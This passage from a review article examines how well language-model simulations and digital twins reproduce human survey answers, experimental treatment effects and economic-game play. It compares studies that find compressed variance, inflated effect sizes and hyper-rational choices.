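| Wrong distributions: Wasserstein distance, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely related: average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
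| Too few dimensions: share of variation that a single dimension explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting: average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Effect-size inflation: simulated effect as a multiple of the human one | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality: excess lean towards the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

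The median share closed was 53.5 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 69.3 percent. No distortion disappeared in the prompted simulations. In the demographic simulation, ideology predicts simulated people's attitudes more than twice as strongly as it predicts real people's. Simulations that use interview and survey data include more conservatives who support legal abortion and more liberals who own guns, but still fewer than there are in reality.

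Some of the remaining compression is probably unavoidable for a method that makes one best guess per person. The decision trees' answers had 0.85 times the human spread, and the interview-and-survey simulation's had 0.87 times. Making one best guess per person seems to explain less of the excess correlation. The decision trees' answers were 1.45 times as closely related to each other as people's answers are, and the simulation's were 1.74 times as closely related.

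An old poll can estimate a population's distribution of answers better than a thousand twins can. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey on the 132 questions that allowed it. The old survey was closer to the participants' answers, with a total variation distance of 0.071, compared with 0.106 for the interview-and-survey simulation. Twins are better for telling individuals apart and for answering questions that no survey has included.

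Opus 5.5 predicted individuals better than the older GPT-4o, but its simulations were no less distorted. It matched 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more survey answers in every type of simulation. Adding interview and survey data to demographics helped both models about equally, by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5. The spread of the demographic simulation's answers fell from 0.94 of the human spread with GPT-4o to 0.70 with Opus 5.5. In the interview simulation, effects grew from 3.3 times the human effect to 5.2 times.

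### Games and experiments

The simulations failed most clearly on the economic games. The demographic simulation's choices were off by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interview-and-survey simulation's by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they were retested.

One reason is that the interviews contained almost nothing relevant. When Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 search 200 transcripts, it found grounds for inferring a person's move in only 5.5 percent of cases, and no transcript stated how the person would play. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

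The model's default behaviour also affects how closely it matches people. In the public goods game, four players each receive $4 and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor, so a player earns most by giving nothing. People contributed 74 percent of their money on average. Opus 5.5 contributed half when it knew nothing about the player, and 56 percent when it had the interview and the survey. This game accounts for more than four-fifths of the measured hyper-rationality. Personal data helped much more in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player choice between cooperating and betraying. The demographic simulation cooperated 98 percent of the time, the interview-and-survey simulation 70 percent, and people 64 percent.

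In the five experiments, the interview-and-survey simulation ranked the treatment effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects, although five studies are too few to establish this firmly. But it greatly overestimated the size of the effects. In one experiment, people expected to be less upset about missing a bonus if a coin flip had decided it than if another person had. This effect was 0.37 standard deviations among humans and 2.71 in the simulation. Overestimating an effect makes a study seem to need fewer participants than it does. Apart from one experiment with almost no human effect, the required sample sizes based on the human results were 21 to 145 participants per condition (or in total, for the experiment in which everyone saw both conditions). Based on the interview simulation's results, 3 to 20 would seem to be enough.

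### What the interviews contributed

Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview's questions and answers, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes of talk. Accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, which kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Random deletion leaves a little of every subject, so a real 24-minute interview would have to cover as many subjects to do as well.

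They also replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed participants' own phrasing. With the summaries, the model scored 68.7 percent and kept 91 percent of the advantage, so it was mostly using what people said rather than how they said it.

For the average participant, the model could look up the answers to about 10 percent of the survey questions in the interview, and the interview implied the answers to another 31 percent. If someone has been on disability benefits for 17 years, for example, they do not have a supervisor at work. The interview revealed far more about people's circumstances than about their political and moral attitudes, and survey answers were the better source for most attitudes. This helps explain why using both worked better than using either alone.

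Interviews may also reduce stereotyping. In *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Park says that people's idiosyncrasies make the models generalise about race less often. The evidence for this has become more mixed. With GPT-4o, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was 2.2 points for the interview simulation and 3.4 for the demographic one. With Opus 5.5, the gap was 3.6 points for the interview simulation and 1.8 for the demographic one. The model may not be the cause of the 3.6-point gap, since people's own consistency differed by 3.7 points between racial groups.

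### Nineteen new studies with less success

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and other matters. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from this dataset had already done well at predicting answers held back from the model, with an accuracy of about 72 percent, or 88 percent normalised. That first test did not compare them with demographic simulation.

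Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Acting as each person's twin, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. The accuracy score gave partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, for example, answering 6 when the person had answered 5 scored 0.83.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with human answers |
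|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic simulation was too small to distinguish from chance. The full twins had a higher correlation, so they were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Two people with the same demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If the demographic simulation answers 3 for both and the full twins answer 3 and 5, both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

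Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The second is stereotyping, as the twins' answers were closer still to those of the demographic simulation. The third is representation bias, as the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias. For example, the twins trusted other people more and were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts were. The fifth is hyper-rationality. The twins were also too well informed, and often answered factual questions perfectly.

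One result suggests that contamination makes twins look more accurate than they are in older tests. People tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests on their own simulations. The simulation built from both interviews and surveys agreed with the actual person on 73 percent of answers, but agreed with a model that had no personal information on only 64 percent, the reverse of Peng's result. It also agreed with the person more often than with the demographic simulation. Simulations built from interviews alone or surveys alone still agreed slightly more often with the demographic simulation than with the person.

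Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate correlations. For personality, Park and colleagues mainly report how well a simulation matches the pattern of one person's scores on five traits, and a model can do fairly well by predicting high scores on the traits where most people score highly. Peng and colleagues calculate the correlation across people, one question at a time. By that measure, the correlation for Park's interview simulation drops from 0.83 to 0.56. That is still far above 0.20, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

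The type of personal data does not explain much either, because Park's survey simulation did about as well as the interview simulation. The choice of model explains little as well. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models and settings, and their highest average correlation was 0.23. In Park's study, rich data already helped about as much with GPT-4o as with Opus 5.5.

The choice of questions seems to matter most. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the same personal data and on up to 650 people's answers to the question being tested. Even with this large advantage, the correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers apparently contained little information about whether someone would share a given article. Answers to the survey questions in Park's study were much easier to predict from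 the information the model already had. Opus 5.5 judged that a person's other survey answers stated or implied 55 percent of the answers to be predicted.

The results of Park's games support this explanation. When the researchers compared people with each other within each game, the interview-and-survey simulation's correlation averaged 0.11, lower than Peng's average. When people played the games again, their choices had a correlation of only 0.44 with their earlier ones, so part of the difficulty is that people play inconsistently.

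The demographic baselines differed too. Peng's included 14 traits, among them income, religion and employment, while Park's had only five. A stronger baseline leaves less for the rest of the data to add.

Park and three of his co-authors have a financial interest in the method. Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. Outside researchers can apply for the survey data, but the interviews remain private. Anyone can download the data from Peng's study.

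Other tests suggest that digital twins work best on questions similar to the data used to build them. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from the survey histories of members of the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch study, and tested them on the same people's later answers. The histories made the simulated distributions of answers more accurate, especially for stable traits and values. They improved predictions for individuals less, and the simulations failed to reproduce how answers were related to one another. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) shows that a method developed on Twin-2K-500 carries over to new people and new products in a pricing task, but does not show that it works for other kinds of question. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of personality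 prediction, many models with low average errors were mostly giving generic answers that ignored the individual.

### What data does a good twin need?

A twin needs information relevant to the questions it will be asked, and data on other subjects adds little. For example, Park and colleagues say an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict how someone exercises. For attitudes, a broad interview of under half an hour and a set of related survey answers would probably provide most of the benefit. For behaviour with real stakes, the researchers suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, but they have not tested this.

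The researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and $30 for the retest, plus small bonuses from the games. Once they had the data, an answer from the interview-and-survey simulation cost about 0.8 cents at list prices, compared with about 12 cents for a human answer in the retest. They would have to ask each participant's simulation roughly 550 questions to recover the $60, even ignoring the difference in accuracy. Simulation therefore suits a panel that researchers will question repeatedly, but for a single survey it is cheaper to ask the people themselves.

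Companies may avoid the cost of collection because they already hold customer records, loyalty-programme data and repeated surveys. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, no published research had yet built twins from such mixed sources. The people in those records may never have agreed to be simulated. Park's participants did agree, after a warning that the researchers could not guarantee complete anonymity, and for 25 years after the study they can ask for their data to be removed. Stanford HAI reports that Park compares a twin to a person's genomic data and argues that the twin should belong to the person it portrays.

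## Can simulations predict how people will respond to an intervention?

People who pretest an advertisement, a health warning or a campaign message want to know how much it will change opinions or behaviour. They usually find out with a randomised experiment. They randomly choose which participants see the message and ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the treatment effect. In a simulated version, a language model answers the questions, only some of the prompts include the message, and the effect is calculated in the same way.

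### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Call the simulation's error e₁ in its average for people who see the message and e₀ in its average for people who do not. Subtracting one average from the other gives

simulated effect = human effect + (e₁ − e₀).

Errors that are the same with and without an intervention cancel when we calculate its effect, but even small errors that differ do not. Suppose that 50 percent of people support a policy without a message and 53 percent support it with the message. A simulation that gives 40 and 43 percent gets the three-point effect right. A simulation that gives 49 and 55 percent is within two points of both figures, yet it doubles the effect to six points. The second simulation would be more useful to a pollster estimating support but less useful to someone choosing a message.

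The two errors can easily differ, because the message appears in only one of the prompts. A person in an experiment may skim the message, distrust it or forget it by the next question, but the model processes every word, and the prompt contains little else that could change the answer. This may be one reason simulated effects tend to be too large.

Interactions are harder to predict than main effects. An interaction occurs when one thing changes the effect of another, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. It is a difference between two differences, so the errors in four group averages have to cancel instead of the errors in two. *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviewing, summarises a test in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The simulations reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions.

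### Seventy American survey experiments

The best evidence for simulated experiments comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, who published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, committing to a plan before collecting data. This left them less room to pick out striking results, so the human effects are a fairly trustworthy standard.

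Ashokkumar and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with the experimental messages and survey questions. The model estimated how each person would answer, and the researchers compared the average answers between conditions. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the human ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper that became the *Nature* article, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects. That correlation means the simulated effects account for about 72 percent of the variation in the human ones.

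The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended (0.90 in the working paper), so recall of published results can't explain this success. Several prominent open-weight models also did well.

The researchers also compared GPT-4 with people who forecast the same results. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts, which are a demanding benchmark because averaging partly cancels individual forecasters' mistakes. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had found much the same in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, which tested forecasts of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

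Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. That suggests people and the model make partly different mistakes.

GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second archive, which contained 15 megastudies and 606 effects, but the correlations were still comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually for the same goal, such as raising vaccination rates. The correlations may have been lower partly because these interventions resemble one another. Across 70 unrelated experiments, a model's score improves if it recognises that people are much easier to influence on some subjects than on others. That knowledge doesn't help someone choose between five versions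 of a vaccination reminder, so the megastudies are probably the better guide to how well a simulation would pick the best version.

Bickley reports that predictions were also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The result for race fits the polling evidence, but Pew found Republicans especially hard to simulate. Both findings on Republicans can be true, because a model can be wrong about a group's opinions and still predict how far a message will shift them.

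### A correct ranking with the wrong sizes

GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. Neither a correlation nor a ranking shows this error. The table gives invented results, in percentage points, for two messages about recycling and one about speed limits.

| Message | Human effect | Simulated effect | Half the simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on recycling | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B, on recycling | 4 | 8 | 4 |
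| C, on speed limits | 3 | 12 | 6 |

The simulation correctly ranks B above A, but it gets the size of both effects wrong. This error matters to a town council that will pay for a recycling campaign only if it raises support by at least five points. The simulation would lead the council to pay for message B, which actually raises support by four.

If simulated effects were always twice the human ones, the council could correct them by halving them. This works for A and B, but the simulation inflates C's effect fourfold, so after halving, C would still seem the most effective message even though B is. Rescaling therefore works only if the inflation is stable across the subjects, outcomes and populations in question. It also can't correct an effect that the simulation predicts in the wrong direction.

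The amount of inflation seems to vary. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, it was well above the factor of two that Bickley gives for GPT-4, and larger with Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o. A researcher would have to estimate the factor again for each model and kind of experiment.

### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

Researchers often have no human experiment to compare with, so they check whether the simulated answers look like human answers and, if they do, trust the simulated effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this is justified. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries each received one of 11 climate change interventions or none, chosen at random. One told people how many scientists agree about the causes of climate change, and another asked them to write a letter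 as their future self.

The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. To measure action, the organisers gave participants a task through which they could have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji converted all three outcomes to a scale from 0 to 100.

They then built a simulated respondent for each participant from facts such as age, education, household appliances, political orientation, and the person's estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt included its text. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and cheap. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two kinds of regression to the human data.

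| Mean absolute error, in points | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models' errors were 7 percent larger than the regressions' when predicting individual answers, but 2.1 times as large when predicting treatment effects. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human answers on both tasks, but the gap was large only for treatment effects.

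The error on individual answers is a poor measure of how well a simulation predicts an intervention's effect, because people with similar profiles give very different answers. These differences make up most of the individual error but average out when a researcher compares two large groups. A simulation that left out the interventions could have had nearly the same individual error while predicting that none of them worked.

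Li and Ji also compared countries and found that those with the smallest errors in individual answers were not reliably those with the smallest errors in effects. The rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, where 1 would mean that both put the countries in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among the ten best countries on both measures. In two more climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in all, more realistic answers again did not consistently go with more accurate effects.

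The comparison of countries calls for some caution because the human effects are themselves uncertain. Li and Ji calculated them separately for each country and intervention, with an average of only about 80 people per condition in each country. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 4 points. Noise of this size would weaken any correlation across countries, but it can't explain why the language models did worse than the regressions, since both were compared with the same noisy results.

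### Choosing a prompt for realism

A researcher who has human answers but no experiment will naturally choose the prompt that reproduces those answers best. Li and Ji did the same, testing several prompts against the answers of 5,093 people who had received no intervention. They then ran two of those prompts on the whole experiment.

One prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. With all three models, this prompt produced the smallest errors in predicting individuals' answers. It also made the predicted effects of interventions less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome, although some of the examples came from people who had received the intervention being predicted. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

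The other prompt had the model reason through a theory of environmental behaviour, first inferring the person's values, beliefs about climate change and sense of obligation, and then predicting the answers. This reduced the effect error in eight of nine combinations and lowered the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, much closer to that of the regressions. Its influence on individual errors was mixed, so a researcher who looked only at those errors could easily have rejected the prompt.

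With the better prompt, even small models can estimate effects more accurately than they do by default. But it is hard to recognise such a prompt without already having experimental results.

Better prompts also improved realism unequally, reducing individual-level errors most in richer countries and in countries where more people use the internet. None of the country characteristics Li and Ji examined was associated with larger improvements in predicting an intervention's effects. Making a simulation more realistic for a neglected population therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions of how that population will respond to a policy.

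### Why was behaviour so hard to predict?

Both the models and the regressions made their largest errors when predicting action. Human participants who believed more strongly in climate change were only slightly more willing to work for trees, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation, and the prompt based on the theory raised it to 0.75.

The interventions showed the same pattern. Among humans, an intervention's effect on belief had almost no correlation with its effect on action (−0.03). In the simulation with the theory prompt, the correlation was 0.82. Anyone relying on that simulation would conclude that interventions that change beliefs also change actions.

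This overly strong link can't be the main cause of the errors, because the theory prompt strengthened it and still gave the most accurate effects overall. Li and Ji tried to weaken the link by telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes. The instruction made the estimated effect on action more accurate for one intervention, made almost no difference for another, and increased the error for the letter from the future self by 8 points.

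Li and Ji also rewrote the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive argument. Reversing the message about scientific consensus reduced the model's overestimate of the message's effect on belief by about 4.5 points, as expected if the model responds to the argument. The estimates for action did not change in a consistent direction. Li and Ji conclude that the models do not capture how a particular intervention leads to behaviour.

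Estimates were also more accurate for messages about what other people do or think than for exercises in imagination. A participant who writes a letter as their future self draws on their own memories and hopes, but the model has only the text of the intervention.

### Weighing the two studies

| | Ashokkumar and colleagues | Li and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Americans | People in 62 countries |
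| Subjects | Many | Climate change |
| Outcomes | Mostly answers to survey questions | Survey answers and a task that led to tree planting |
| Models | GPT-4 and prominent open-weight models | Three small models |
| Main measure | Correlation with human effects | Size of the error in each effect |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' use of different measures. Inflated effects can leave a correlation intact but increase the errors that Li and Ji measured. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 got the effect sizes wrong, so the studies agree on that point.

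The choice of model probably matters too, but neither study shows how much. GPT-4 was much larger than any model Li and Ji used, and they say that larger or newer models might behave differently. Their result is still relevant in practice because people often run large simulations on cheap models. Hewitt and colleagues' public website for predicting experiments uses GPT-4o-mini to save money, and the high correlations they reported for GPT-4 may not apply to it.

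There is less reason to think that the choice of countries was decisive, because wealth and similar national characteristics did not consistently predict where Li and Ji's simulations were accurate. This is despite the fact that models might be expected to do best in the United States, since they learn from so much American text. Behaviour explains part of the difference, because the models' errors were largest there, but they also did worse than the regressions on belief and policy support.

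On this evidence, a strong model can often rank written messages by their effect on Americans' survey answers, but its estimates of the size of those effects can't be trusted, and a ranking that is accurate for attitudes may not be accurate for behaviour. Li and Ji therefore recommend using simulated effects to screen designs before a human study. Hullman and colleagues similarly suggest simulating a planned experiment to find out whether participants might misunderstand the task, to get an idea of the direction of an effect, and to choose among designs. A mistake in screening does less harm than a mistake in a final estimate, because the experiment that follows still uses human participants. However, screening can lead researchers to discard a good message without ever testing it on people.

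### Field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they take a job or enrol in health insurance. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to extract each study's design and conclusions, for a total of 1,261 conclusions. They also used it to write two false versions of each conclusion, one with the direction reversed and one with no relationship. For example, if a study found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions would be that vouchers increase employment and that they make no difference to it.

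OpenAI's GPT then received the design and had to choose among the three conclusions. It was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. This is an impressive score for predicting real behaviour, but the task was easier than estimating an effect, because Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from the conclusions and left only the direction to predict. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because a reader with common sense could rule out many of the false conclusions. The model predicted the result directly from a description of the study, without simulating any participants.

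When Chen and colleagues repeated each question several times, GPT was right almost every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18 percent. Taking the most common of several answers would therefore correct few mistakes, and a model that gives the same prediction every time may still be wrong. Experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially difficult to predict.

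Most of these studies were public well before the models' training ended, so GPT may have memorised some of the results. Chen and colleagues checked papers from 2024 separately, but economists often circulate drafts years before publication. Recht reports a more recent test by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found in October 2026 that language models were surprisingly accurate at predicting the results of randomised trials published that year. The trials came from the American Economic Association's registry.

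### Predictions made before the answers exist

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* advises researchers to register in advance what a simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with, and what will count as success. If they also register the predictions before anyone has collected the human data, the model cannot be recalling the results, and the researchers cannot have adjusted their prompts to fit them. Verasight did this informally when it froze its Senate forecasts.

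*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated respondents using the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of the city of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The researchers built 1,271 simulated respondents, each from one person's demographic traits and answers to 258 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1 answered 22 questions for them that were new to the 2026 survey, and the researchers registered its predictions on July 8, before the survey began. Later, 1,161 residents answered the same questions.

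Bafna and colleagues wanted to help survey designers decide which questions to include. A question is of little use if nearly everyone gives the same answer, and more valuable if it reveals differences between groups. Designers can choose using a ranking of the questions, without exact percentages, so the researchers measured how well the simulated rankings matched the human ones. To find the highest agreement they could expect, they split the human sample at random and compared the rankings from the two halves.

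| Property used to rank the questions | Simulation compared with half the human sample | Two halves of the human sample compared |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.51 | 0.55 |
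| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The simulation came close to the ceiling for city and county residents and for employment, though the ceiling for employment was low because the human sample included only 51 unemployed people. It ranked the average answers far better than two simple statistical methods, which scored 0.22 and 0.19. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the survey in 2024, so the model might have learned the earlier results. Without those ten questions, the correlation with the full human sample's average answers rose to 0.80.

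The ranking of differences between conservatives and liberals failed. Most of the questions were about local matters such as shops, travel and open windows, on which the two groups hardly differed, so even the human ranking was mostly noise.

The simulated answers themselves were often unrealistic, and their distributions differed detectably from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85 percent of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real ones. Only 4 percent of simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56 percent of real ones.

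As in the experiments with messages, the simulation predicted the direction of differences between groups better than their size. It usually predicted which group would give the higher answer. But when Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference, ignoring which group was higher, the simulation's ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the human one only for city and county residents, at 0.48.

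The Baltimore results support using simulations to choose survey questions more than to choose messages, because the results are about a difference between groups rather than a treatment effect. City and county residents differ in many ways that show up in their earlier answers, whereas the two groups in an experiment are alike except for the message. Even for questions, the evidence comes from one metropolitan area and from unusually detailed personas. Bafna and colleagues have not yet tested whether designers who see the rankings make better choices than those who run a small human pilot.

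## Do models make economic and strategic choices the way people do?

Economists often study choices with games, in which each player's earnings depend on what everyone does. A language model can play such a game and can also predict how people will play it, but these are different abilities. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster may still be bad at predicting a beginner's next blunder.

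Many studies measure how a model plays a game, then draw conclusions about how well it can predict human play. The researcher gives the model the rules, asks for a move, repeats this many times, and compares the moves with those of human players. A model whose moves match might be a useful stand-in for people, but one whose moves differ may still be able to predict human play, which this method doesn't test.

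### The first simulated experiments

Horton, Filippas and Manning, who proposed *Homo silicus*, gave the model its preferences in the prompt. Suppose a prompt describes somebody who cares only about fairness, and the model splits a sum of money equally. This shows that the model can work out what follows from that preference. It doesn't show how many people have the preference, so an economist simulating a population has to get the mix of preferences from somewhere else.

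Aher, Arriaga and Kalai wanted to reproduce human behaviour, including its mistakes. The newer models' perfect answers to their estimation questions exposed a lasting problem, which is that a model has to simulate people's errors even when it can produce the correct answer. Few people know the melting point of aluminium, for example, so realistic guesses would vary widely.

More detailed personas have not solved this. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were also too well informed and too rational, even though each twin's prompt included answers from the person it simulated to 85 questions on cognitive ability and to 16 experiments on common biases and rules of thumb.

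### The 11–20 money request game

In a strategic game, the best choice depends on what the other players will do. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a simple example in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

No pair of fixed requests is stable. If both players ask for 20, either could ask for 19 and earn 39. The best reply to 19 is 18, the best reply to 18 is 17, and so on down to 11. The best reply to 11 is 20.

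The game does have an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, with probabilities that leave neither of them anything to gain by changing. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request that players use must also earn 20 on average. Write p₂₀ for the probability that the other player asks for 20. Asking for 19 earns

19 + 20 × p₂₀,

which equals 20 only if p₂₀ is 5 percent. Asking for 18 earns 18 + 20 × p₁₉, so p₁₉ must be 10 percent. The same step gives 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16. These add up to 75 percent, and the remaining 25 percent falls on 15. Nobody asks for less, because a request for 14 would earn only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19.

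People seem to reason in a limited number of steps instead. The obvious starting point is 20, the largest sum. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, which takes one step of reasoning. A player who expects 19 asks for 18, which takes two, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. Among the 108 people in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, the typical request was 17, which takes three steps, whereas in equilibrium half of all requests would be for 15 or 16.

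A player gains nothing by thinking further ahead than everyone else. The table compares the equilibrium with an invented group in which nobody thinks more than three steps ahead.

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium share | Share of the invented group | Average earnings against that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 10% | 20 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 21 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22 |
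| 17 | 3 | 20% | 40% | 23 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 0 | 24 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 0 | 15 |

The best request is 16, one below the group's most common choice. A player who follows the equilibrium earns 20.75 on average, only slightly more than someone who asks for 20 without thinking, because a quarter of the equilibrium requests are for 15, one below the best request. Relying on a wrong model of the group also lowers earnings. If a simulation predicts that half the people will ask for 20 and half for 19, a player who trusts it will ask for 19 and expect to earn 29 on average, but will earn 21 against the real group.

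### How eight models played it

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta play the game 1,000 times each in early 2024. The advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19, which correspond to zero or one step of reasoning. GPT-3.5's requests instead covered every level of reasoning and varied more than people's did. None of the models reproduced the human distribution, and the larger ones were not consistently closer to it.

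The models also reacted to changes in the game differently from people. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive as a starting point, and people respond by choosing 19 more often and taking fewer steps overall. GPT-3.5 moved towards 12, a depth of eight steps, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their requests. Changes that should make no difference often affected the models' choices. For example, GPT-4 took fewer steps when given the same rules in Chinese instead of English.

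A request for 19 is the right choice for a player who expects the other to ask for 20, so it does not prove that a model reasons badly. In the basic prompt, Gao and colleagues also asked the model for its own request, not for a prediction about people. But they then tried telling the model to play as a human, and giving it the demographic traits of 143 Americans who had played the game. The personas did not make the requests more varied or more human.

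When Gao and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, Claude 3 Opus said its large requests were fairer to the other player, which the researchers attribute to post-training. It also sometimes misunderstood the rules and assumed that asking for one shekel more would earn the bonus. But such explanations are weak evidence of why a model chose as it did. GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 to a fear of losses, yet it made the same choice in a variant that fixed the size of the loss.

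Examples of human play were of limited help. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper brought their requests closer to the human ones, but a clear difference remained. Only GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the choices and reasons published in that paper, produced a distribution that the researchers could not distinguish from the human one. The training and test data came from the same experiment, so this result shows that the model could copy the answers but doesn't show that it could predict play in a new game.

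Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game partly because it is less famous than others. Earlier studies had found that language models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, a guessing game that appears in many textbooks. When Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to state the rules of both games, accuracy was 75 to 100 percent for the beauty contest and close to zero for the 11–20 game. This familiarity makes success in the beauty contest less convincing as evidence of reasoning, although knowing the rules doesn't prove that a model has memorised how people play.

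All eight models are more than two years old, and newer ones may play quite differently. Repeating the test on newer models would not settle the question, because their training data may include the paper by Gao and colleagues as well as the original experiment.

### Newer models in bargaining, trust and guessing games

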